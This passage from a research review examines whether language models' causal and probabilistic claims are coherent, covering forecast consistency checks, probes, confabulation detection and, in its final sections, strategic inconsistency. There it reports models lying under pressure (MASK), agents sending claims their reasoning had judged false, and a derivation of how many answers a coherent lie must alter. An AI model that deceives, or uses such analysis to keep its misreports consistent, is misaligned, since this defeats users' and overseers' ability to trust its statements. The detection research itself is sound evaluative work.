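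A model's answer can also depend on whether a causal question is in the active or passive voice. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compares answers to "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" for links in causal chains about the climate. The models were reasonably consistent when the stated direction was correct, but much less consistent when the questions reversed cause and effect. A coherence test needs reliable "no" answers to false claims as well as "yes" answers to true ones, so it should include several wordings of the reversed questions.

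### Interventions and counterfactuals

In other studies, researchers supply the causal model and check whether a language model's answers follow from it. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) described two independent causes of one effect to people and to four language models, then asked how likely each variable was given the others. Learning about one cause should not change the estimated probability of the other unless the effect is also known.

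The answers of people and all four models departed from this independence, Claude's the least. When told that the effect had occurred, Claude and GPT-4o rated one cause as less likely if there was evidence for the other, a pattern called "explaining away". Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 did not show this pattern.

Treating the causes as associated contradicts the graph in the question, but the answers could still be coherent, because they could fit a graph with a two-headed arrow between the causes. The model may have used prior information that the causes go together in real life instead of the instruction that they don't.

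Counterfactual questions are harder than questions about interventions because they are about what would have happened in a particular case whose outcome is already known. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests this by giving a model a short computer program with a hidden variable and the result of one run. The model has to infer the hidden value and then work out the result under a different input. In the interventional version, the prompt includes the hidden value.

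Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, were almost perfect on the interventional version in code but scored less than half as well on the counterfactual version. When the programs contained loops that repeat until a condition is met, most other models scored below 10% on counterfactuals, although they could score over 70% on interventions.

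Those scores measure accuracy, since the program determines the right answer. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) states a requirement closer to coherence, which is that an ideal model would answer the factual and counterfactual versions of every question from one set of potential outcomes. A model that has trouble inferring hidden values could fail this requirement even if its general causal claims are consistent with one another, so a tester should score claims about individuals separately from claims about averages.

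A more recent experiment suggests that models can answer consistently once they have a graph to refer to. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B reads a causal premise, writes a graph that summarises it, and uses the graph to judge a hypothesis. With its own graphs, the model made 9 errors in 128 problems. When the researchers substituted correct graphs, it made 4. In two repetitions, the correct graphs reduced the errors from 15 to 5 and from 18 to 4.

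Most of the errors occurred because the model failed to produce a graph, and few came from misreading one. Conflicts between separate conversations may have a similar cause, since a model that answers each question without a shared graph has nothing to keep its answers consistent, even if it could reason correctly from such a graph.

### Answers about sets of three or more variables

A short search found no study that runs a full integration algorithm, such as ION-C, on a language model's answers about overlapping sets of three or more variables, although such a study may exist. Jahn and Janzing list statements about small subsets as future work.

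Several projects do combine a model's causal claims, but by other means:

- *CausalSteward* (2026) divides the variables into groups, assesses each group, and then has a language model propose arrows between the groups.
- *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) collects statements on many topics and draws an arrow for each one. It treats every distinct phrase as a separate variable.
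- *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) merges 18 responses for each network, from three models with two levels of detail and three repeats. Every prompt lists all the network's variables, so there are no partly overlapping sets to compare.

Triplet voting comes closest, because its sets of variables do overlap. But it compares the answers one pair at a time, so it can miss a contradiction even when the vote is unanimous. Suppose a model gives these four answers, each of which lists every direct effect within its set:

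| Variables in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Smoking, tar, cancer | smoking → tar → cancer |
| Smoking, mutations, cancer | smoking → mutations → cancer |
| Smoking, tar, mutations | smoking → tar, smoking → mutations |
| Tar, mutations, cancer | tar → cancer, mutations → cancer |

Each pair of variables appears in two triplets, and the two always agree about it. Voting therefore produces a graph with no loops, in which smoking causes cancer through tar and, separately, through mutations. But in the top answer, smoking affects cancer only through tar. No joint graph fits all four answers, for the reason given earlier, so ION-C would return "unsatisfiable".

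It isn't known how often language models make this kind of mistake. Loop counts and scores for pair answers can't detect it, so the published results could understate incoherence. Strict thresholds could also make them overstate it.

### Current models and missing comparisons

The published tests show that several widely used models have given answers about pairs of variables that no single acyclic graph can fit, sometimes with their earlier answers in context. They are much weaker evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026, because the loop counts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of the ten models Jahn and Janzing tested date from 2025. More capable models tended to do better in both of Jahn and Janzing's experiments, so newer models may well be more coherent. The better results might also come from following the prompt's thresholds more closely.

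The pair questions for seven variables would cost little to repeat with newer models, adding the fresh conversations, rewordings and baselines described earlier.

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes a more demanding method, which Ambuehl and Huang developed in 2025 for research on people. They ask a person for the probability of every outcome under every intervention on a set of variables, then check whether some weighted average of causal graphs could produce all the answers. The average allows for someone who is unsure which graph is right, whereas Jahn and Janzing's test would count that person's changing answers as a conflict. The drawback is that the method requires many questions. A tester has to cover 19 situations for three yes-or-no variables, counting the one with no intervention, and 2,059 for seven.

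## Studies of coherence in models' probabilities and beliefs

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. For example, a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain are incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. Researchers who study language models' probabilities have measured how much incoherence disappears when they reword the questions, and whether incoherent answers are more often wrong. Most published tests of causal claims don't show either.

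### Checking forecasts without knowing the outcome

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on questions that nobody could answer yet. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is wrong.

The researchers scored violations from 0 to 1 and called any above 0.2 strong. GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite had strong violations in 10.9% of cases. Its forecasts strongly violated Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A), in 58.8% of cases. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. The researchers also asked identical questions four times and found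 that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen with paraphrases.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the errors of GPT-4 and three other models followed a pattern known from people. One explanation is that each answer is a compromise between the speaker's underlying probability and a starting guess of 50%. Suppose the compromise is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1:

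| Event | Underlying probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B without A | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rows should add up to the third. The underlying probabilities do, but the answers add up to 0.60. A stable conflict between answers can therefore come from how a speaker turns probabilities into answers, even if the probabilities are coherent. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation, although their data didn't rule out a rival explanation based on random noise.

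*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the checks to ten rules and scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke most of the rules often. On questions from prediction markets, 58% of its pairs of forecasts for an event and the event's opposite were at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 50% and 60%.

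Forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the rule. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the law of total probability, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would satisfy several of the rules.

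Newer models rarely break the simplest rules of probability. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in 0% to 10% of cases. But the same models got the direction of a dose-response relationship wrong in about 28% to 33% of cases. Dose-response judgments are closer to causal claims because they concern how an outcome changes with the size of a cause. Probability theory alone doesn't require the outcome to move steadily in one direction, so this test also depends on using relationships where it does.

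### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a rule that connects a direct judgment to the judgments behind it:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over every possible state *z* of some other variable

The model has to infer the other variable from records in the prompt. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt states that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, that 65% of sources are careful, and that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. It also lists how each source's past reports turned out. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open, but the prompt doesn't state whether the Gazette is careful.

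Potash asks five questions in separate calls, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The correct answers are:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant will close | 0.307 |
| The Gazette is careful | 0.258 |
| The Gazette is careless | 0.742 |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful | 0.114 |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless | 0.374 |

The last four answers imply the first, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Suppose a model gives the last four correctly but puts the chance of closure at 0.40. Potash measures the gap, called the residual, in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Here the residual is −0.405 − (−0.814), or about 0.41. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. For probabilities near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

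Other items involve machine faults or claims made up of several linked statements. Some versions state every number, and others use only words such as "usually". Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so the study can compare coherence with accuracy, although measuring the residual doesn't require the correct answers.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A residual of 0.41 could be an accident of wording. To find out, Potash asked some items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The analysis treats each residual as a fixed part plus noise:

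*r*ᵢₖ = μᵢ + *e*ᵢₖ

Here *i* is the item, *k* is the wording, μᵢ is the incoherence that remains whatever the wording, and *e*ᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². The variance of the three residuals for an item, averaged over all items, estimates σ². The persistent residual is then:

√(average of *r̄*ᵢ² − σ²/3)

where *r̄*ᵢ is the item's average residual over the three wordings. If the quantity under the root is negative, the persistent residual counts as zero.

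Suppose there are only two items. The first has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the second has −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. Their means are 0.4 and 0, and their variances are 0.01 and 0.13. The average variance, 0.07, is the estimate of σ², so the rewording noise is √0.07, or about 0.26. The average of the squared means is 0.08, so the persistent residual is √(0.08 − 0.07/3), or about 0.24. All of the persistent incoherence comes from the first item, because the second item's residuals average to zero.

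Subtracting σ²/3 corrects for the noise that remains after averaging three answers. Without this correction, a perfectly coherent model with rewording noise of 0.5 would appear to have a persistent residual of about 0.29.

The same method would work for numerical causal claims, using the gap between the total effect given in one of the model's answers and the total implied by its other answers.

However, Potash's three wordings differ only in their opening words, so any distortion caused by the rest of the prompt will look persistent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of 14 related outcomes for a stock's next daily return, one outcome per conversation. Adding an irrelevant note, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, often increased incoherence. If such a number pulled the probabilities of an event and its opposite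 towards 70%, the two would add up to more than 100% under all three wordings.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that repeating the questions did little to reduce incoherence. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, 95% of answers were identical in all five repeats, so there was little noise to average out. Asking about all 14 outcomes in a single query removed almost all the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent within one conversation but often incoherent across separate ones.

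### Results for seven models

The table gives Potash's main results in log-odds, with 95% intervals for the persistent residual. The mean residual is the average size of the gap over 90 items in the first wording.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
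| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT and Claude Opus differed by less than 2 percentage points, on average, from what their other answers implied. Potash detected persistent incoherence in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, because their intervals exclude zero. This doesn't mean that GPT is less coherent than Opus, because the interval for Opus includes GPT's estimate. GPT's answers varied less with wording, which made a small persistent residual easier to detect.

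The split is useful for comparing Gemini and GLM, which have the same mean residual and similar noise. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, while many of Gemini's stayed on one side of zero, so averaging several wordings would help GLM more. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because it was nearly exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

In most models, the persistent incoherence varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't correct it. It also depended on the kind of question. No model's mean residual was above 0.055 when the source and machine-fault items stated every number, but on claims with several linked parts and only verbal evidence, Gemini's reached 0.64 and Haiku's 0.80. A causal question about a long chain of effects, with no numbers in the prompt, is more like those verbal claims than the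 items that stated every number.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working towards an answer. The models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero. With only 83 checks per model, Potash could have missed small effects.

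Li, He and Li (2026) separated noise from incoherence in *Beyond Calibration* by repeating identical questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. For example, if Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1.06 the first time and 1.04 the second, the noise estimate is 0.02/√2, or about 0.014, well below the violations of 0.06 and 0.04. Over 480 such pairs, Jev's average violation was 0.064, about five times its noise. This method doesn't measure noise from rewording the questions.

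### Whether incoherent answers are less accurate

Potash found that, in all seven models, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. GPT had only two items above 0.5 and Opus four, so their ratios are very uncertain.

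Part of this link is arithmetic. If the direct answer and the one implied by the other answers differ by 1, the sizes of their errors must add up to at least 1. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.46, even if incoherence carried no other information about the model. Errors shared by both answers would lower this figure. The observed correlations therefore aren't strong evidence that incoherence is a sign of deeper unreliability.

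A large residual can still flag answers for checking, because at least one of them must have a large error, but it doesn't show which answer to keep. On items with residuals above 0.5, the answer implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. A small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the average error still ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 on items with residuals of 0.1 or less. Some of that error comes from the items that use words instead of numbers, where a model may reasonably take "usually" to mean a different probability from the one Potash used.

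Comparing models gives a stronger correlation. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. A model's rank also doesn't show which of its answers to distrust, whereas Potash's item-by-item comparison can help identify them.

### Why almost every model passed the causal check

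One group of Potash's items asks about interventions. A fictional lab has recorded how 500 batteries performed after slow or fast charging:

| Production line | Slow-charged batteries that kept over 80% of capacity | Fast-charged batteries that kept over 80% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 22 of 108 (20.4%) | 20 of 113 (17.7%) |
| Newer | 182 of 233 (78.1%) | 31 of 46 (67.4%) |

Of the slow-charged batteries, 204 out of 341, or 59.8%, kept their capacity. This exaggerates the benefit of slow charging, because technicians used it mostly on batteries from the newer line, which lasted longer. The back-door adjustment corrects for this by taking the success rate of slow charging on each line and weighting it by that line's share of all the batteries:

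0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

Potash asked each model for the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging, and separately for the numbers needed to calculate it. For five of the seven models, the average residual was 0.002 or less. DeepSeek and GLM averaged 0.030 and 0.047, each because of one wrong answer about the same table. DeepSeek put the success rate under imposed slow charging at 0.6735, which is the share of slow-charged batteries that kept their capacity. Its answers about the two production lines implied the correct figure of 0.605. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

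These items are easy because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The table provides the data, and according to the text, the production line is the only factor that affects both the charging method and the outcome. Each question therefore has one answer that the model can calculate, and correct answers to all of them are automatically coherent. The lab is fictional, so the model has no stored belief about it to retrieve. Passing shows that a model can do the adjustment when given the causal graph and the data, but it doesn't show that the model's beliefs about smoking or schooling are coherent.

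Removing the table would test the model's stored beliefs, but the back-door formula would no longer be a fair standard. The model might answer as if some other factor also confounded the charging method and battery life, so its answer could differ from the formula's result without contradiction.

The law of total probability avoids this problem if every question is about the same intervention, because it then holds for any causal graph. For example, a tester could ask about people who are made to smoke. Suppose the model answers that 80% of them would develop heavy tar deposits, and that lung cancer would develop in 15% of those with heavy deposits and 5% of the others. It should then put the overall risk at 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 13%. If it answered 20%, no causal graph could reconcile its answers, even one that added confounders the answers hadn't mentioned. By asking each question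 in several wordings, the tester could also separate how much of the gap is noise from how much is persistent incoherence.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

All the tests so far rely on a model's answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes instead. Its probes are small classifiers that take the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a statement and predict whether the statement is true.

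The researchers trained probes on statements about city locations, medicines and word meanings, each labelled true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. For 12 open-weight models, the probes estimated the probability of each label. They then trained a second set of probes on conditional statements of the form "Given *x*, *P*" to estimate how likely *P* is given *x*.

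To measure a belief's stability, the researchers take the other statements that the probe doesn't classify as false. Stability is the share of these statements that, when assumed true, leave the belief's probability above a threshold. Two beliefs can be equally strong but differ in stability. For instance, a model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway would be less stable than its belief about Paris.

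The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent. A single joint distribution could produce the probabilities of both statements and the conditional probability for at most 0.21% of pairs of statements. But the adjustments needed to make the probabilities coherent were small, typically 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

The small distances may be due in large part to how the researchers trained the probes. They labelled each conditional statement by applying a fixed rule to the truth of its two parts, which guaranteed that the labels were coherent. A probe that predicted these labels well would give nearly coherent probabilities even if the language model never connected the two statements. To judge how much the model contributes, we would need to know how coherent equally accurate probes would be if their errors were unrelated.

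Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability and asked the model whether each statement was true. They then challenged the model three times, with prompts such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved, in either direction.

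The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, with medians of about 1 to 3 percentage points. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. Stability therefore seems to predict something about behaviour that the strength of a belief alone doesn't, but it only weakly predicts how a particular model will respond.

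### What a probe measures that an answer does not

A model's answer depends on the format of the question as well as on what the model represents. Li and colleagues compared two ways of reading probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B. One used the probability the model gave to "yes" as the first word of its reply, and the other asked it to write down a probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second. The two methods usually erred in opposite directions, so they can't both be accurate readings of one underlying belief.

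A probe can detect changes that a model's answers don't show, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The paper distinguishes contradictory answers from cases where the answers stay consistent but the object the model internally favours changes, which a coherence test of the answers would miss.

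However, a probe finds whatever internal pattern best predicts the labels used to train it, and the model may not use that pattern when it answers. Dies and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as estimates of support for a statement, not direct observations of the model's beliefs. Their results also depended on the type of probe, with a simpler one giving larger departures from coherence and less consistent links with behaviour.

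Models' decisions are a third source of evidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares them with the probabilities the models state. It points out that a decision-maker can really hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, so a model's incoherent answers may still accurately report what guides its decisions.

To probe causal claims, a researcher would have to train the probes on statements about interventions, labeled using experiments that have already settled the question. Probes trained on conditional statements such as "Given that the pavement is wet, it rained" can't distinguish observation from intervention, because that statement can be true even though wetting the pavement doesn't cause rain.

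## Telling noise, confabulation and strategic inconsistency apart

Suppose a language model answers that smoking deposits tar, that tar causes cancer and that smoking has no effect on cancer. The conflict remains after the tester has checked the definitions, the population and the prompt's thresholds. The tester's next step depends on why the model gave these answers. Averaging over many wordings helps if the answers are noisy, but if the model is misreporting what it represents, averaging only gives a more precise estimate of the misreport.

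### Five explanations and what they predict

A model's causal claims may conflict because it has no firm answer, so chance and wording decide its output. It may read an ambiguous question in two ways. It may have learned about tar in one setting and cancer in another without connecting the two. It may be confabulating, which means giving a fluent, specific answer without stable knowledge to support it. Or the conflict may be strategic, meaning that the model misreports some of what it represents to pursue a goal, which could come from an instruction or training.

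| Explanation | Same question repeated | Question reworded | Where the conflicts fall | Higher stakes or another audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Answers vary | Answers vary | Scattered, mostly on close calls | No consistent change |
| Ambiguous question | Steady, or split between two readings | Conflict disappears once the wording fixes the meaning | Around one variable or one verb | No change, unless the audience suggests another reading |
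| Unreconciled fragments | Steady | Steady | Where two familiar topics meet | No change |
| Confabulation | Details vary | Details vary | On obscure variables and mechanisms | No consistent change |
| Strategic inconsistency | Steady | Steady | Around claims that matter to some end | Answers shift towards that end |

These are only tendencies, and there are counterexamples to every row.

Repeating a question doesn't always reveal noise, because a model can give the same answer every time to one version of a question and a different answer to an equivalent version. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the format of multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On a set of medical questions, the models' overall accuracy barely changed, but their answers to more than half of the questions changed with the prompt. One differing answer is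 enough for a question to count towards that figure, so they also calculate the probability that two randomly chosen versions agree, and treat an answer as dependent on the prompt if this is below 0.8. With 15 wordings of a yes-or-no causal question, a 14–1 split gives 0.87 and a 13–2 split gives 0.75, so only the second would count as noisy.

If a new wording removes a conflict, the original question may still have been clear. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly in another form. The name comes from research on people, who often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah's. In tests of two small models on trivia questions, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions. A wrong answer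 counted as one if the model answered any variant of the question correctly, so some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

A model's causal claims can conflict persistently even when it doesn't have to combine scattered pieces of knowledge. In Potash's study, DeepSeek V4-Pro had more persistent incoherence when the prompt stated every number (0.36 in log-odds, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.57) than it had overall. Nothing in the task gave the model a reason to mislead anyone.

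### Detecting confabulation by sampling

In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a detection method in *Nature* that much later work builds on. They reasoned that an answer with no knowledge behind it will come out differently each time. The tester asks one question repeatedly, and a second program groups the answers that imply each other, so that "it lowers blood pressure" and "blood pressure falls" count as the same. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for the score, known as semantic entropy, where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*:

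semantic entropy = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times for the main way schooling affects health. If the model answers income four times, safer jobs three times, diet twice and sleep once, the score is 1.28. If it answers income every time, the score is zero. This method is less informative for yes-or-no questions, because the score can't exceed 0.69 and two random answers agree at least half the time. A tester who suspects that a causal claim is confabulated should therefore also ask for the mechanism.

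Semantic entropy can't detect an invention that comes out the same every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. They measured the chance that semantic entropy ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, that chance was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

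The low scores partly follow from the definition, since entropy is close to zero whenever all the samples agree. A more worrying result is that larger models made no fewer self-consistent errors, although they made far fewer errors that varied between samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's false answers on one dataset were identical in all ten runs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that never varied were wrong.

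It is less clear how many of these repeated errors are confabulations, partly because researchers use the word in opposite ways. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) uses it only for wrong answers that vary, and notes that the 2024 work deliberately set aside misconceptions, lies and reasoning failures. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that no rewording corrects. A model that repeats a false answer may have learned a common misconception, in which case the answer has a stable source.

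Unanswerable questions help separate misconceptions from inventions because the model can't have learned a correct answer, although it could have learned a popular speculation. Chauhan put 500 of these questions to three models and found that the models gave confident fabrications and repeated them from sample to sample. Some detectors compared repeated answers, some used the probabilities the model gave to its words, and others asked a language model to judge the answer. The best detector of each kind scored between 0.48 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

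In Kim and colleagues' tests, 36% of wrong answers were confidently wrong in every version of the question. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", this fell to 4%, because the model then expressed doubt in at least one version of most of those questions. The remaining errors were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of them, compared with 34.2% before. The researchers used up to 30 rewordings, but about ten gave mostly the same labels.

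One false claim can also make the next ones look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers by four small Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in each series, and these later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones. By then, the first false claim was part of the text the model was continuing. If this also happens with causal claims, a model that invents a link between schooling and sleep early in a conversation could give steady, coherent answers about everything that follows from it. Asking each question in a fresh context removes this effect.

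Asking a second model the same question can also help detect confabulation. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, the larger model, consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one wrong answer. If two unrelated models agree on a surprising causal claim, confabulation is a less likely explanation, although both may have learned the same misconception.

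### Models that have the right answer and give another

A model that answers correctly in one context and wrongly in another can appear to be lying. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as this kind of "strategic inconsistency", and distinguishes it from guessing, which varies, and hallucination, which it treats as consistently wrong. Wu, Du and colleagues tested 16 models on puzzles that closely resemble causal chains. Each prompt contains a list of who can contact whom, a rule that contact passes along a chain, and a question about whether the first person can reach the last. In some puzzles one link is missing, so the answer is no. A follow-up question covers a shorter stretch that includes the gap.

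One of their scores is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The other compares the two kinds of puzzle:

intention score = log (share of complete chains answered correctly / share of broken chains answered correctly)

A score far from zero means the model leans towards finding paths or towards denying them, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a hidden goal. For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, but they consider high values on both strong evidence of it.

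But a model with no hidden goal could also get high values on both scores. Suppose it follows short chains perfectly but tends to assume that a path exists when it loses track of a long one. It might answer 90% of complete chains correctly and 30% of broken ones. Its intention score would be log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1, and its other score would be 0.7. The researchers also ask every question in reverse, which cancels a preference for the word "yes" but not a habit of assuming that paths exist. That habit would also explain why both scores rise with difficulty.

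High confidence doesn't show that an inconsistency is strategic either, because a model can make steady, confident errors about something it knows without any motive. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that three small models consistently answered correctly, then asked the same questions in other settings without trying to manipulate the models. Highly confident answers made up 9% to 43% of the errors the models made despite having the knowledge, and these errors tended to recur across prompts.

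Changing the stakes gives better evidence of strategic inconsistency. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answer to a neutral question with what it says under pressure, such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood. They ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers disagree, they record no belief rather than a lie, which keeps many unstable confabulations out of the count of lies. Ten well-known models from early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Those rates are out of date, but the method is still good.

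Pressure can also change a model's answers for reasons other than strategy. In Dies and colleagues' study, models changed their answers when the researchers simply asked them to think again, which gave them no reason to lie. A change counts as evidence of strategy only if it consistently favors the suspected goal.

Lying and sincere error can blend within one task. *Trilemma* (2026) examined 20 agents that had acknowledged in their written reasoning that a claim was false before they sent it. An automated judge found that 18 of them had argued away their doubt before sending the claim, and that 12 had ended up treating it as true. Those 12 might give answers that fit the false claim if questioned afterwards in the same context.

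### The cost of a coherent lie

A speaker who denies one true effect usually has to deny others to stay coherent. If the claims are directed, we can calculate exactly how many must change. The derivation below is original.

Suppose that *A* affects *B* and that the speaker's honest list of total effects obeys the chaining rule. Let *k* be the number of variables that the list places between *A* and *B*, meaning that *A* affects each one and each one affects *B*. To deny *A* → *B* without breaking the rule, the speaker also has to deny *A* → *M* or *M* → *B* for each such variable *M*, because keeping both would imply *A* → *B*. Each *M* requires a different denial, so at least *k* + 1 claims have to change, including *A* → *B* itself.

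Take the chain smoking → tar → mutations → cancer, where *k* = 2. The honest list has six effects, one for each pair. A speaker who denies that smoking affects cancer has to deny at least two more, and there are four ways to choose one link for each variable in between:

| Denied along with smoking → cancer | Do the remaining claims obey the chaining rule? |
|---|---|
| smoking → tar and smoking → mutations | Yes |
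| tar → cancer and mutations → cancer | Yes |
| smoking → tar and mutations → cancer | Yes |
| smoking → mutations and tar → cancer | No, because smoking → tar → mutations requires smoking → mutations |

The first option works for any number of variables. The speaker denies that *A* affects *B* or any of the *k* variables between them. This could break the chaining rule only if the speaker still claimed *A* → *Y* and *Y* → *Z*, where *A* → *Z* is one of the denied effects. But *Z* is either *B* or a variable that affects *B*, so *Y* affects *B* too. *Y* is therefore one of the *k* variables, and the speaker has denied that *A* affects it. Removing arrows can't create a loop either, so *k* + 1 changes are always enough. In a chain of seven variables, hiding the effect of the first on the last requires changing 6 of the 21 claims.

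A speaker has to change more answers to keep a false denial consistent if the answers also have to fit data. Smoking is correlated with tar, mutations and cancer, so a speaker who denies that smoking affects any of them has to blame confounding for the correlations. If the honest answers included no confounding for those pairs, the speaker has to change six answers instead of three. The speaker has to change fewer answers if they are numbers, because changing one total effect doesn't create a contradiction. Yes-or-no questions are therefore better at exposing a single false denial, as long as the tester includes several variables between the cause and the effect.

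A speaker who changes only one claim leaves *k* broken chains, and all the smallest conflicting subsets of answers contain that claim. Random errors would usually be more scattered. However, an honest speaker can produce the same pattern. In Johnson and Ahn's study, the people who denied that sex causes nausea gave one answer that conflicted with their other answers, and they had no reason to lie.

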